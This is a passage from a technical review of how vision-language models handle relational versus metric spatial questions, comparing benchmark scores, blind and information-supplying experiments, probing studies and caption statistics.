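Relational questions are the easiest by raw score and the hardest by the other two measures. Even their lead in raw score depends on how Wu and colleagues sort the tasks. They class judging whether the camera went straight or turned as relational, but it requires following a movement, so it is a dynamic question with a relational answer. Without this task, the relational average falls to 38.1, almost the same as the static metric average.

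The margin over chance depends on what counts as guessing. Wu and colleagues argue that a guesser who knows nothing about the data could pick any number, so any guess is arbitrary. They reject the most frequent answer as a baseline because it uses information from the answer key. But even before it sees the video, a model can draw on general knowledge, such as roughly how fast people walk. On VSI-Bench, always giving the most frequent answer scored about 30 on object size, room size and distance. If a typical answer also scored 30 on OpenBench, the margin would shrink to 8 points for static metric questions and to zero for kinematic ones. Relational questions, with a margin of 16 points, would be easiest by this measure too.

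A small gap between model and human scores can also mean that both did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 6 points of people on distances, but people scored only 39. Errors in the answer key may have contributed. Wu and colleagues revisited two of their sites, measured the positions of objects by hand, and found that their recorded positions were off by an average of 0.68 m in a mall and 0.79 m on a campus. If the true distance between two objects is 4.0 m and the key is off by 0.8 m, the correct answer gets a mean relative accuracy of 0.7 when the key is too high and 0.5 when it is too low.

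The human sample is also small, at about 30 questions per task, so the margin of error on a multiple-choice task can reach 18 points either way. The 60-point gap on direction is far larger than that, but differences of 5 or 10 points between tasks are unreliable.

GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B also answered the same 270 questions. Both got their highest average on relational questions and were furthest behind humans on them, as Gemini was. GPT-5 averaged 24.5 on both static and kinematic quantities. Qwen did better on kinematic quantities (34.6, including 52.3 for how far the camera had travelled) than on static ones (23.3), although Wu and colleagues describe measured movement as a universal failure. Their description fits displacement better, since none of the 27 models they tested on the full benchmark scored above 27 on how far an object had moved.

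### What a picture leaves undetermined

A model that sees only a picture has a disadvantage on metric questions that has nothing to do with language. If an object of height $H$ faces a camera at distance $Z$, its height in the picture is

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length, which measures how strongly the lens magnifies. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a mug 10 cm tall at a distance of 1 m is 100 pixels high in the picture. So is a 20 cm mug at 2 m, and so is a 10 cm mug at 2 m if the focal length is 2,000 pixels.

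If everything in a scene doubled in size, including all the distances, the picture would stay the same. Answers about what is left of, behind or closer to what would also stay the same, but every answer in metres would double. A picture can therefore be enough to answer a relational question but not the metric question about the same two objects. The metric question also requires information about scale, such as an object of familiar size seen through a camera whose focal length the model knows or has correctly assumed.

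Zhang and colleagues tested how much a model depends on the camera. They trained a small version of Qwen2.5-VL to locate objects in three dimensions from single frames, then tested it on resized frames. Shrinking a picture to 80% has the same effect as shortening the focal length to 80%. A model that still uses the original focal length will therefore overestimate every distance by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, placing an object at 2 m at 2.5 m. The model's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects while penalising false detections, fell from 45.7 to 24.3 on the shrunken frames and to 31.6 on frames enlarged by 20%. Resizing doesn't change which object is on the left, so a purely relational test would have been a poor way to detect this fault.

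The argument shows only that a picture contains enough information to answer relational questions when the objects are visible. These questions can still be hard for a model that fails to extract that information, as the scores on direction suggest.

### Answering after an imagined movement

*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares relational and metric answers about scenes that a model has to imagine changing. Each question comes with a picture and a description of one object's movement, and is about the scene afterwards. All the questions are therefore dynamic, but some have relational answers, such as whether the object will be to the left of another, and others depend on a distance threshold, such as whether it will be within a given number of centimetres.

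The team built the real-image test from recordings of robots moving objects on tables. They measured how far an object had moved between an early frame and a late one, described that movement in words, and worked out the answer from the late frame. They also gave the width of a visible object as a guide to scale. They kept only questions whose answers were clear despite measurement errors, which left 1,083 test questions.

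Twelve volunteers from the researchers' laboratory gave 403 answers to 240 of these questions. To save money, the team gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, only half of the questions. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, answered a fifth. Liu and colleagues group three relational categories (closer to, closest three, and left or right) and two threshold categories:

| | Relational | Distance threshold | Drop |
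|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 87.2 | 71.3 | 15.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.2 | 85.6 | 8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89.5 | 80.6 | 8.9 |

Here relational questions were easier by raw score for people and both models, but the models' lead over people was larger on thresholds. GPT-6 Astra beat people by 7.0 points on relations and 14.3 on thresholds, and Claude Fable 5.1 beat them by 2.3 and 9.3. Two participants said judging centimetres from a single picture felt unnatural.

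The separate categories show that the relational group is incomplete. The last column estimates the share of questions that GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, could solve, on the assumption that it guessed blindly on the rest:

| Category | Chance | Humans | GPT-6 Astra | Solved without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest three objects | 7.0 | 87.2 | 95.4 | 95% |
| Left or right | 50.0 | 86.7 | 95.0 | 90% |
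| Closer to | 26.7 | 87.8 | 92.4 | 90% |
| Number of objects within a threshold | 25.1 | 63.5 | 82.3 | 76% |
| Within a threshold or not | 50.0 | 81.0 | 87.6 | 75% |
| Hidden or visible | 50.0 | 73.6 | 84.4 | 69% |
| Closer to the camera or not | 50.0 | 70.4 | 76.4 | 53% |

The last category is a plain relational question about which of two things is nearer, but GPT-6 Astra did worst on it by both measures. Liu and colleagues left it out of their relational group, and including it would narrow the gap between relations and thresholds.

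People often answered as if nothing had moved. They were right on 84% of the questions whose answer stayed the same after the movement, but on only 68.5% of those whose answer changed. When the movement changed the answer to a question about depth order, they were right 54% of the time, and every wrong answer was the one that would have been right before the movement. They also did worse when the movement was longer than 15 cm (72%, against 82% for shorter movements).

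To measure how much having to imagine the movement lowers scores, the team asked models the same questions with the late frame in place of the early one, so that the movement had already happened. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 3.1 points lower when it had to imagine the outcome than when it saw it. For Claude Fable 5.1, the gap was 5.0 points at low effort and 1.4 at the highest. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 13.0 points lower, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, did better imagining the outcome (65.0%) than seeing it (60.4%).

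On half of the test, 3.1 points is about 17 questions, so GPT-6 Astra's loss is small but probably real. It accounts for about 30% of the model's errors. The other 70% or so would remain if the model were shown the result, which suggests that reading the scene is the larger problem even in questions about movement. The movements were also simple. In each one, a single rigid object slid to a new place without turning, and nothing happened afterwards.

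FlowBench also has 714 questions about simulated rooms. On two relational tasks in these rooms, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort scored 98.0% on left or right, where chance is 50%, and 23.3% on naming the three closest objects, where chance is 5%. On counting the objects within a threshold, it scored 39.7% at its highest effort and 19.0% at low effort, below the 25% chance level. Seeing the outcome didn't help on these scenes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in estimating distances, because the moving objects are smaller in the picture and the differences between distances are finer than in the robot scenes.

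People also had trouble naming the three closest objects in the simulated rooms, scoring 25.0% compared with 87.2% on the robot tables. They gave only 120 answers across the eight simulated categories, so the individual figures are rough, but the gap between 25.0% and their 86.7% on left or right is large. Questions about closeness are easier when the distances differ more. If three chairs are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m from a table, picking the closest takes nearly as much precision as measuring the distances, even though the answer is a word rather than a number.

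### Answers in metres

GPT-6 Astra looks much weaker on distance when it has to give a number. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), by the Ropedia Research Team, introduces a large collection of 3D scans of homes, workplaces and streets. The team wrote 500 questions about 20 of the scanned scenes and tested twelve models on them. The following scores are percentages correct:

| Question type | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
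|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 79.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Relative position | 78.3 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| Depth | 65.1 | 97.6 | 91.6 |
| Rotation | 36.1 | 69.9 | 72.3 |
| Translation (change of position) | 20.2 | 54.8 | 50.0 |
| Distance | 17.9 | 33.3 | 27.4 |

All twelve models had raw scores of at least 74% on height and relative position, but none scored above 34% on distance or 55% on translation. Only 84 of the 500 questions need a number, and there are 84 distance questions, so the depth and height questions probably have answers in words, such as which of two objects is higher, and count as relational.

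The team marked a distance as correct if it was within 10% of the true value, or within 10 cm for short distances. If the true distance is 2.0 m, an answer of 2.24 m counts as wrong, although it would get a mean relative accuracy of 0.8 on VSI-Bench or OpenBench. The 27.4% was therefore scored by a stricter rule than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 33.8 on OpenBench distances. There are no human scores to show how many people could meet the 10% requirement.

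The test's rules probably also explain why GPT-6 Astra scored 87.6% on FlowBench's questions about whether a distance is within a threshold. Those questions have only two possible answers, FlowBench excludes close cases, and the model could compare the distance with an object's width. A distance question can thus be easy or hard for the same model, depending on how exact the answer must be and whether the question gives a reference for scale.

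The distance scores have also improved less than the others. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored 17.9% on distance, but on depth GPT-4o scored 69.9% and GPT-5 scored 92.8%. GPT-6 Astra got five fewer distance questions right than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference too small to rank the two.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?*, reached a similar conclusion from a broader collection. Their SIBench combines about 8,800 questions from nearly 20 benchmarks into 23 tasks. They conclude that models are competent at qualitative relations and poor at estimating quantities. Their own scores support this for some models only:

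| Task | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 79.8 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
| Size of an object | 60.9 | 59.7 | 76.5 |
| Speed and acceleration | 46.1 | 40.3 | 57.5 |
| Reasoning from an imagined viewpoint | 29.0 | 27.0 | 45.8 |

GPT-5, the best model overall, did better on object size than on relations. All three models did worst on the imagined-viewpoint task. Since the tasks come from different benchmarks, with different scenes and scoring rules, comparisons between rows are less reliable than in OpenBench or FlowBench.

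### From the camera's left to somebody else's left

Scores differ as much among relational questions as they do between relational and metric ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro has scores on many of these tests, so its results can be compared across them. BLINK is a general test of visual perception, and the other tests in this section don't use its scenes.

| Relational question | Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
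|---|---|---|
| How two objects lie in one picture | BLINK | 91.6 |
| Which object is nearer to the camera | CV-Bench | 91.0 |
| Which object is nearer to another | CV-Bench | 90.7 |
| Questions from the camera's viewpoint | OmniSpatial | 74.5 |
| Closest object, in a video of a room | VSI-Bench | 58.9 |
| Closest object, in a video mostly taken outdoors | OpenBench | 50.0 |
| Direction from another spot, in a room | VSI-Bench | 42.4 |
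| Questions from somebody else's viewpoint | OmniSpatial | 38.0 |
| Direction from another spot, mostly outdoors | OpenBench | 28.1 |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the scenes and chance levels differ, but their order makes sense. On the highest-scoring questions, the model can read the answer from one picture, sometimes just from which object is further left. On those in the middle, it has to combine video frames, since the objects may never appear together. On the lowest-scoring questions, it also has to work out how the scene looks from somewhere the camera has never been.

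As an example of that last step, suppose a camera looks across a square. A bench stands 8 m straight ahead, a litter bin 2 m straight ahead, and a signpost 6 m ahead and 3 m to the right. Is the signpost to the front-left, front-right, back-left or back-right of somebody standing by the bench and facing the bin?

That person is looking back towards the camera, so her left is the camera's right. If positions are written as metres to the right and metres ahead, the bench is at (0, 8), the bin at (0, 2) and the signpost at (3, 6). Subtracting the bench's position gives the direction in which she faces, $a = (0, -6)$, and the direction of the signpost, $b = (3, -2)$. Two short calculations give the answer:

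$$a_x b_y - a_y b_x = 0 \times (-2) - (-6) \times 3 = 18$$

$$a_x b_x + a_y b_y = 0 \times 3 + (-6) \times (-2) = 12$$

The first result is positive, so the signpost is on her left. The second is also positive, so it is in front of her. The correct option is front-left, even though the signpost appears to the right of the bench in the picture.

Only the signs of the two results matter. Misplacing any one of the three objects by a metre would not change the answer, but could make an answer about distance wrong. The direction question therefore requires much less precision than a metric question about the same objects. Yet no model that Wu and colleagues tested on the full benchmark scored above 36% on it, so precision cannot be the main obstacle. The model has to find the three objects, place them roughly on a plan, and rotate the plan.

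In *OmniSpatial*, moving from the camera's viewpoint to somebody else's lowered people's scores by 4 points and o3's by 29. When o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed an example about facing a vase, they confused frames of reference. A model that keeps using the camera's left and right would call the signpost "right", and it would be wrong on every question where the person faces the camera and the object is clearly to one side.

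Such a habit could push a score below chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 2.8% on OpenBench's direction questions, where blind guessing would earn 25%. It must have been choosing wrong options systematically, unless the scoring program misread its replies. *ReVSI* also suggests trouble with rotating the scene, since Qwen3-VL-32B did worse than guessing when the imagined person faced away from an object.

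## Experiments that take information away or supply it

A wrong answer to a distance question does not show which step the model got wrong. To say how far apart two objects in a video are, a model has to find them, estimate where each one is, work out how the camera moved between the frames that show them, and calculate the distance. Right answers are ambiguous too, because a model can say that a cup is on a table, or that a door is 2 m high, without using the video.

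Researchers separate these possibilities by changing what the model receives. If they withhold the picture and the score barely falls, the picture contributed little. If they put the cup under the table, or shrink the table, a model that relies on usual positions and sizes will answer wrongly. If they supply the objects' positions as numbers and the score becomes nearly perfect, the model's earlier errors did not come from the arithmetic.

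### Withholding the picture

Wu and colleagues ran blind tests on seven of the nine OpenBench tasks, using one model from each of six families. On average, vision added between 2.2 points (GPT) and 12.4 points (Gemini) to the models' scores, compared with 22.6 points for people. The table gives the gain from vision on each task:

| Task | Kind | Humans | Gemini | GPT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
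| Which object is closest | relational | 60.7 | 15.3 | −3.3 | 5.2 |
| Direction from a given spot | relational | 23.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 4.1 |
| Distance from the camera | static metric | 8.8 | 17.7 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Distance between two objects | static metric | 13.5 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| Number of objects within a given distance | static metric | 16.5 | 24.3 | −0.2 | 8.2 |
| How far an object moved | kinematic | 7.9 | 2.6 | −13.6 | −10.0 |
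| Speed of an object | kinematic | 37.5 | 7.2 | 15.1 | 18.7 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models lack metric perception and rely on language priors instead. Gemini's results don't fit that conclusion well, because Gemini gained more from the video than people did on all three static metric tasks. People's average gain was larger mainly because of their gains on judging speed and on finding the closest object, which is a relational question. The conclusion fits the displacement results better. The GPT and Qwen models were less accurate at estimating how far an object had moved with the video than when they guessed without it.

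A model's score without the pictures measures guessing only if the model answers. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (Li and Yu, 2026) introduces CRISP, a benchmark built from 1,162 photographs, half of indoor scenes and half of streets. The objects are numbered in the pictures and the questions refer to them by number, so the wording doesn't reveal whether "object 4" is a cup or a car. Without the pictures, six open models scored between 22 and 34, while random guessing would earn about 26. Gemini 3 Flash scored 53 with the pictures and 8 without them, far below random guessing, because it often refused to answer. About 18 points of its 45-point gain from the pictures therefore reflect the refusals, and the rest is improvement on random guessing.

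### Breaking the usual pattern

Blind tests leave out the picture, but a test can also keep the picture and make it unusual. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, did this for relations with a benchmark called What'sUp. They took 820 photographs in sets of four, using a tripod so that almost nothing changed within a set except the position of one object. One set shows the same mug on a table, under it, to its left and to its right. The model has to pick the right caption from four that differ only in the preposition. Because each pair of objects appears once with each preposition, a model that always answers "on" scores 25%, the same as random guessing.

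In half of the photographs, one of the objects is a table or chair, so one arrangement is more common than the others. The other half show two objects of similar size on a black tabletop, where no arrangement is more likely than another.

The 18 models scored between 24% and 48%, while people answered all of a sample of 100 questions correctly. Most of these models, such as CLIP, rate how well a caption matches a picture. They are far weaker than current vision-language models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Kamath and colleagues also tested whether CLIP-style models represented "on" and "under" consistently across objects. They took the list of numbers that a model assigns to a picture of a mug on a table, subtracted the list for the mug under the table, and added the list for a bowl under the table. If the representation were consistent, the result should be closest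 to the picture of the bowl on the table. This happened 9% of the time, compared with 61% for the same calculation with colours, such as a red mug and a yellow one.

Newer models do much better on plain relations even when the question gives no clue to what is usual. On CRISP's questions about direction from the camera's viewpoint, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% and GPT-5.2 71%. Random guessing would score between 25% and 50%, since some questions have two options and others four.

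An easier way to break the pattern is to flip a photograph. If a model says that the boy is left of the cat in both the original and the mirror image, one answer must be wrong, so the check needs no answer key. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for avoiding such contradictions, and its accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the correct answers. They infer that the model already had much of the ability before this training. However, a model that always confused left with right would also pass the check.

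To test questions about quantities, Wu and colleagues built two sets of synthetic rooms with the same layouts but changed the sizes of the objects in one set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on object size fell from 54.7 in the normal rooms to 28.3 in the altered ones. Its distance score also fell, but by less, possibly because the model used the objects' expected sizes to judge distance. People's scores hardly changed, so the pictures must have contained enough information to answer the questions.

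Mean relative accuracy gives partial credit for answering with an object's usual size, even when the object has been enlarged by half. If a table that is normally 75 cm high is 112.5 cm high in the altered room and the model answers 75 cm, the error is a third of the true height. That is within four of the ten tolerances, so the answer earns 0.4. A score of 28.3 therefore does not mean that the model noticed the change about half the time.

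### Which questions are easier to guess

Language priors help with both relational and metric questions, but on current benchmarks they inflate metric scores more. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much of a benchmark a model can learn to answer without images. They divided the questions into five parts, trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been used for testing.

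On VSI-Bench, this training raised the model's score from 25.5 to 39.1 on multiple-choice questions and from 24.0 to 46.0 on numerical questions. The numerical questions include counting, and more than half of the counting answers are "2", so not all of the larger gain comes from sizes and distances. Object size is the clearest case of a guessable quantity. Brown and colleagues gave a simpler program a set of statistics for predicting an object's size, and it relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. Some kinds, such as dishwashers, barely vary in size.

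Relational questions can be just as guessable when a benchmark reflects typical arrangements. CV-Bench has 64 questions about whether books or some other object are nearer to the camera, and the answer is "books" in 60 of them. A bookcase is never the nearer object in the 42 questions that include one. Designers can fix this by balancing the arrangements, as Kamath and colleagues did. Sizes are harder to balance because real dishwashers are all about the same size, so designers have to build artificial rooms, as Wu and colleagues did, or drop the most predictable questions.

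Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench in this way. Without the video, a video model they had trained on similar questions scored 44.7 on the full benchmark and 32.0 on the reduced one. With the video, its score fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7.

Gemini's results on OpenBench differ between formats in the same way. Subtracting the gains in the table above from Gemini 2.5 Pro's main scores gives its scores without the video. These are about 27% on direction, close to the 25% chance level, and about 24 on speed and displacement, where the questions are numerical and the chance level is supposedly zero.

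The format of a question can also reveal its answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduced BedBench, a set of questions about objects made of small coloured cubes. When the researchers offered five options for the number of cubes in a fixed layout, one model scored 100% without any pictures by always choosing the third.

### Handing over the geometry

Wu and colleagues also did the reverse of a blind test. They took the question of how far apart two objects are and gave the models the information needed to answer it, one piece at a time. The two objects may appear in different frames, so the calculation has to allow for the camera's movement:

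$$d = \lVert (R\,p_2 + T) - p_1 \rVert$$

$p_1$ is the first object's position as seen from the camera at one moment, and $p_2$ is the second object's position at a later moment, again as seen from the camera. $R$ describes how the camera turned in between, and $T$ how far it travelled. The expression in brackets converts the second object's position into the camera's coordinates at the first moment. The bars give the distance between the two points.

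Suppose a mug is 3 m straight ahead of the camera. The camera then moves 1 m forward and turns 90 degrees to the right, and now a lamp is 2 m straight ahead. In metres to the right and metres ahead, as the first camera would measure them, the mug is at (0, 3) and the lamp at (2, 1). The distance is

$$d = \sqrt{(2-0)^2 + (1-3)^2} \approx 2.8 \text{ m}$$

A model that ignored the movement would treat both objects as straight ahead, at 3 m and 2 m, and answer 1 m.

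The table gives the mean relative accuracy of two models, out of 100, as Wu and colleagues supplied more information:

| What the model received | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Video and formula | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Also the position of one object | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| Also the positions of both objects | 33.8 | 40.0 |
| The camera's movement, but no positions | 32.5 | 22.9 |
| Positions and movement | 98.8 | 98.8 |
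| Positions and movement, but no formula | 59.2 | 85.4 |

In the baseline (top row), both models had the formula but had to read all its inputs from the video, and both scored under 20.

Supplying the two objects' positions raised both scores by 16 to 21 points, so locating objects is part of the problem. The models still had to estimate the camera's movement and could get it wrong. Supplying only the movement helped Qwen about as much as supplying the positions, but it raised Gemini's score by less than 4 points, so Gemini's main difficulty was locating the objects.

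Both models scored 98.8 when everything was supplied, which shows they can do the calculation and write down a distance in metres accurately. But they no longer needed the video, so the result does not show how well they would use a clearer one.

Removing the formula while keeping the numbers tests whether a model can work out the method. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models lack the geometric knowledge to do this, but that conclusion fits only Qwen, since Gemini still scored 85.4.

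With CRISP, Li and Yu similarly gave models a list of every marked object's true size and distance from the camera, plus its direction and distance from one central object. With the list and no picture, accuracy reached about 80%. GPT-5 Mini's performance with the true list fits poorly with the idea that words suit language models better than numbers. It got 100% on numerical distance questions, which it could mostly look up, but only 49% on direction questions, compared with 76% from the picture alone. Li and Yu suspect that it interpreted "left" or "in front of" from a different viewpoint than the one used in the list.

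### Right answers without a matching scene

CRISP mainly tests whether a model's answers agree with its own account of the scene. Each model had to answer the questions and write its own version of the list described above, estimating sizes and distances from the picture. A program then worked out answers from that list and compared them with the model's direct answers.

In one case, the question was whether object 1 or object 5 was closer to the camera. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered "object 5", but its list put object 5 at an impossible distance of zero metres.

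The comparison revealed two different faults:

| Model | Direct answers | Answers worked out from the model's own list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.8 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.7 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.4 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.3 | 52.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.8 | 37.8 |

The weaker open models gave better answers than their lists could support, which suggests that they used shortcuts. The lists from GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models supported better answers than the models gave, so these models had read more from the picture than they used. Li and Yu had switched off extended reasoning for these models, so turning it on might close some of this gap.

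A mismatch doesn't prove that a model guessed. A person can tell which of two objects is nearer by seeing which one hides the other, without estimating any distance, and a model might do something similar. The program also fails on about 5% of the questions even with a perfect list. Li and Yu describe their categories as patterns of behaviour and don't claim to know the mechanism.

Making a model use its own list doesn't reliably improve its answers. When Li and Yu gave the models their own lists along with the picture, most scored lower overall, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash improved. The lists helped most models with questions that take several steps, but errors in the lists lowered their scores on simple questions by more.

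### Whether a number stands for a length

A model can produce a plausible "1.2 m" without connecting it to any particular length in the picture. *SPACENUM* tests that connection in both directions. In half of the test, a camera in a simulated room moves or turns by a known amount, such as 0.8 m forward or 30 degrees to the left. The model either sees the first view and the amount and picks the resulting view, or sees both views and picks the amount. In the other half, two objects in a scene fix the axes of a map, and the model matches a third object's coordinates to a picture.

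Random guessing would earn 30.0% on average, and the 18 open models scored between 28.5% and 39.8%. Part of the small gains over guessing probably comes from an uneven answer key. On the simplest maps, which have two options, five models all scored exactly 71% on desktop scenes and 67% on rooms, most likely because each kept choosing the same option.

Larger models got only a few more questions exactly right, but when they chose the wrong amount of movement, it was usually closer to the true one. This suggests that they have some sense of magnitude that is too coarse to distinguish 0.8 m from 1.0 m.

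The researchers then tried to find the cause by changing one thing at a time:

- Adding objects to serve as reference points, or removing clutter, changed scores by at most 2.5 points, usually for the worse.
- Writing the numbers as words made little difference. Converting metres to centimetres helped two of the larger models by 3 to 5 points on camera movement but did nothing consistent for the maps.
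- Letting the models write out their reasoning typically changed scores by less than a point.
- Replacing the pictures of the maps' scenes with simple drawings of points or boxes substantially improved the models' ability to read off coordinates.

The last result indicates that the models have difficulty getting from a photograph-like picture to a layout. The drawings helped and changing the format did not. If the trouble were with numbers themselves, we would expect the reverse. None of the strongest commercial models were tested, and the main test allowed no written reasoning, so the near-random scores describe only open models answering immediately.

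### Mental rotation with a tool

When a question involves movement, the information a model lacks may be the picture that a person would imagine. Hayashi and Hirata (2026) tried supplying that picture in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, using 40 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a small stack of cubes and three others, one of which cannot be a rotation of the first. People get about 79% right, and random guessing would get 33%.

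GPT-5.2 scored 50% unaided. Hayashi and Hirata then connected it to a program that held a 3D model of each stack. GPT-5.2 could give commands such as "left 30", and the program sent back a picture of the stack after the turn. Instead of imagining the rotation, GPT-5.2 could turn a stack until it matched the original, or find that it never matched.

| Help given to GPT-5.2 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
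| None | 50% |
| Rotation tool, at least five rounds of commands | 50–62.5% |
| Rotation tool, with a prompt to view the stack through a full circle | 52.5% |
| Tool that also resets the stacks to the same standard view | 85–97.5% |

Each puzzle is worth 2.5 points, so with the ordinary tool the model solved, at best, five more puzzles than it did without help. The reset made the large difference because stacks with the same shape then looked identical, and the model could solve the puzzle by comparing pictures. GPT-5.2 could compare matching views well enough, but it could not steer the tool to produce them, and it mostly used the extra pictures to describe each stack in words.

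The full-circle result is harder to interpret because a circle shows many sides of a stack but, as Hayashi and Hirata point out, may not include the matching view.

A simpler test suggests why steering was so difficult. GPT-5.2 was given two pictures of a stack, one before and one after a 15-degree turn, and asked which way the stack had turned. It was right for one of six directions. When the stack had turned down, the model answered "up" and explained that the top was visible. In another test, the model had up to 12 rounds to turn one stack until it matched another, and it succeeded in 14 of 80 cases. VGGT, a program trained to work out camera positions from pictures, gave the correct rotation in 41 of the 80.

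### What the tokens carry

In their survey, Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to a gap between language and continuous geometry, which widens when models "compress high-dimensional perception into discrete tokens". If this gap could not be closed, models of this design would remain unable to answer metric questions, and it would be natural to ask them relational ones.

"Discrete" can refer here to a model's output or its input. The output tokens include digits, and the two models that scored 98.8 on OpenBench distances wrote their answers in digits. The input picture is split into separate patches, but the numbers that describe each patch can vary continuously, so the format allows them to encode the difference between an object 2.0 m away and one 2.1 m away. The remaining question is how much of this detail they encode in practice.

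*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B to check whether it encodes which of two objects is nearer to the camera. In every layer of the language model, the probe identified the nearer object more than 97% of the time on computer-generated scenes and 83% to 92% of the time on photographs. It did equally well on photographs with combinations of objects absent from its training data, so it wasn't just relying on patterns such as cups usually being nearer than sofas.

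Nearer and farther are relations, however, and estimating a distance is harder. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) probed Qwen3-VL for the depth of each patch. A linear probe could read depth accurately in the first layer, but its average error was twelve times larger in the last. A more flexible probe was as accurate in the last layer as the linear probe was in the first, so the depth information was still there, but in a form that was harder to use. When the researchers wrote clean depth information directly into the language model's record of the picture, the model could use it.

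BedBench shows the sharpest contrast between the information a model receives and the answers it gives, though for counts rather than distances. Its hardest task is to say how many cubes of each colour an object has. People were right 93% of the time, and the best of 16 models was right 7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B scored 3%, but a probe on the image information entering its language model recovered every count correctly for 65% of the objects. Training the language model further, without changing the part that processes images, raised Qwen's score to 69%.

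Even then, the model used them inconsistently. When asked which colours were most common, it answered correctly 35% of the time from the pictures and 74% of the time when it received its own counts as text.

VGGT is a transformer, like a language model, and also takes in pictures as tokens. It failed mostly on steep tilts and sideways rolls. Hayashi and Hirata attribute this to training on upright scenes and conclude that training limits general models more than architecture does.

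These results contradict the claim that discrete tokens cannot represent continuous space. Poor reading of distances from images is also only part of the explanation for models' failures. It accounts for much of the failure on OpenBench, where supplying positions and camera movement solved the problem. But GPT-5.2's lists in CRISP and Qwen's cube counts show that models also fail to use information they have already extracted.

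None of these experiments settles how fine the spatial detail can be. The probes recovered the order of two objects, approximate depths and small whole numbers, which is less precise than measuring the gap between a mug and a laptop to the nearest centimetre. The most capable models have outperformed people on one coarse version of this task, FlowBench's questions about distance thresholds. Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, note that the models did so without 3D input or a special geometric component, and say they cannot tell from their results whether scale, training data or something else was responsible.

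## What spatial training data contain, and what training on them changes

The developers of the strongest models don't publish their training data, but researchers can search several open collections. Relations are rare in these collections, as are distances and movement. If models were good at relations because of what they have read, relations should be much more common than the other two. Experiments that add spatial examples to the training data help to show which weaknesses more data can repair.

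### Relations are rare in captions

Vision-language models learn what words look like largely from pictures with captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched four collections for phrases such as "right of". They then read 100 matches from each collection to estimate how many described a position visible in the picture, since "right of way" doesn't. They did the same for numbers of objects and for words of time such as "before" and "after". The table gives their estimates, as percentages of the texts in each collection:

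| Collection | Relations | Numbers of objects | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (captions from web pages) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| Training text of LLaVA-1.5, an open model | 4.7 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Training text of Molmo, an open model | 2.2 | 16.8 | 0.3 |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, about thirty times the estimate for all the relations combined. Numbers of objects are mentioned more often than relations in every collection, although the study did not count mentions of distances or sizes.

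Other counts differ in detail because they use different word lists. Kamath and colleagues (2023), in their study of What'sUp, found common spatial prepositions in 0.2% of LAION captions. Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024), in *Getting it Right*, found "next" in 6.2% of the COCO captions they examined, "behind" in 1.1% and "left" in 0.16%. *What's left can't be right* (2023) reports that about one in 500 COCO captions contains "left" or "right".

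The 2026 study attributes this to reporting bias, people's habit of leaving out what seems obvious or irrelevant. Someone captioning a photograph will write "a cat and a dog" because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the position mattered and leave unclear whose left was meant. This habit presumably keeps distances out of captions too, since few people would write "a mug 38 cm from a laptop".

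Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by having people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 8 captions described a relation and 2 used language about before or after. When the instructions asked for objects' positions, 21 described a relation and 1 used language about before or after. When the instructions also asked about time, 44 used such language, so people evidently can describe positions and time when they have a reason to.

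### Why scarcity doesn't settle the matter

These counts complicate the claim that models learned relations well from language. CLIP-style models learned them badly. Those tested in the 2026 study scored between 26% and 31% on the half of What'sUp that uses tables and chairs, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers also compared 32 such models of different sizes, the largest trained on tens of billions of examples, and found no sign that scale helped with relations.

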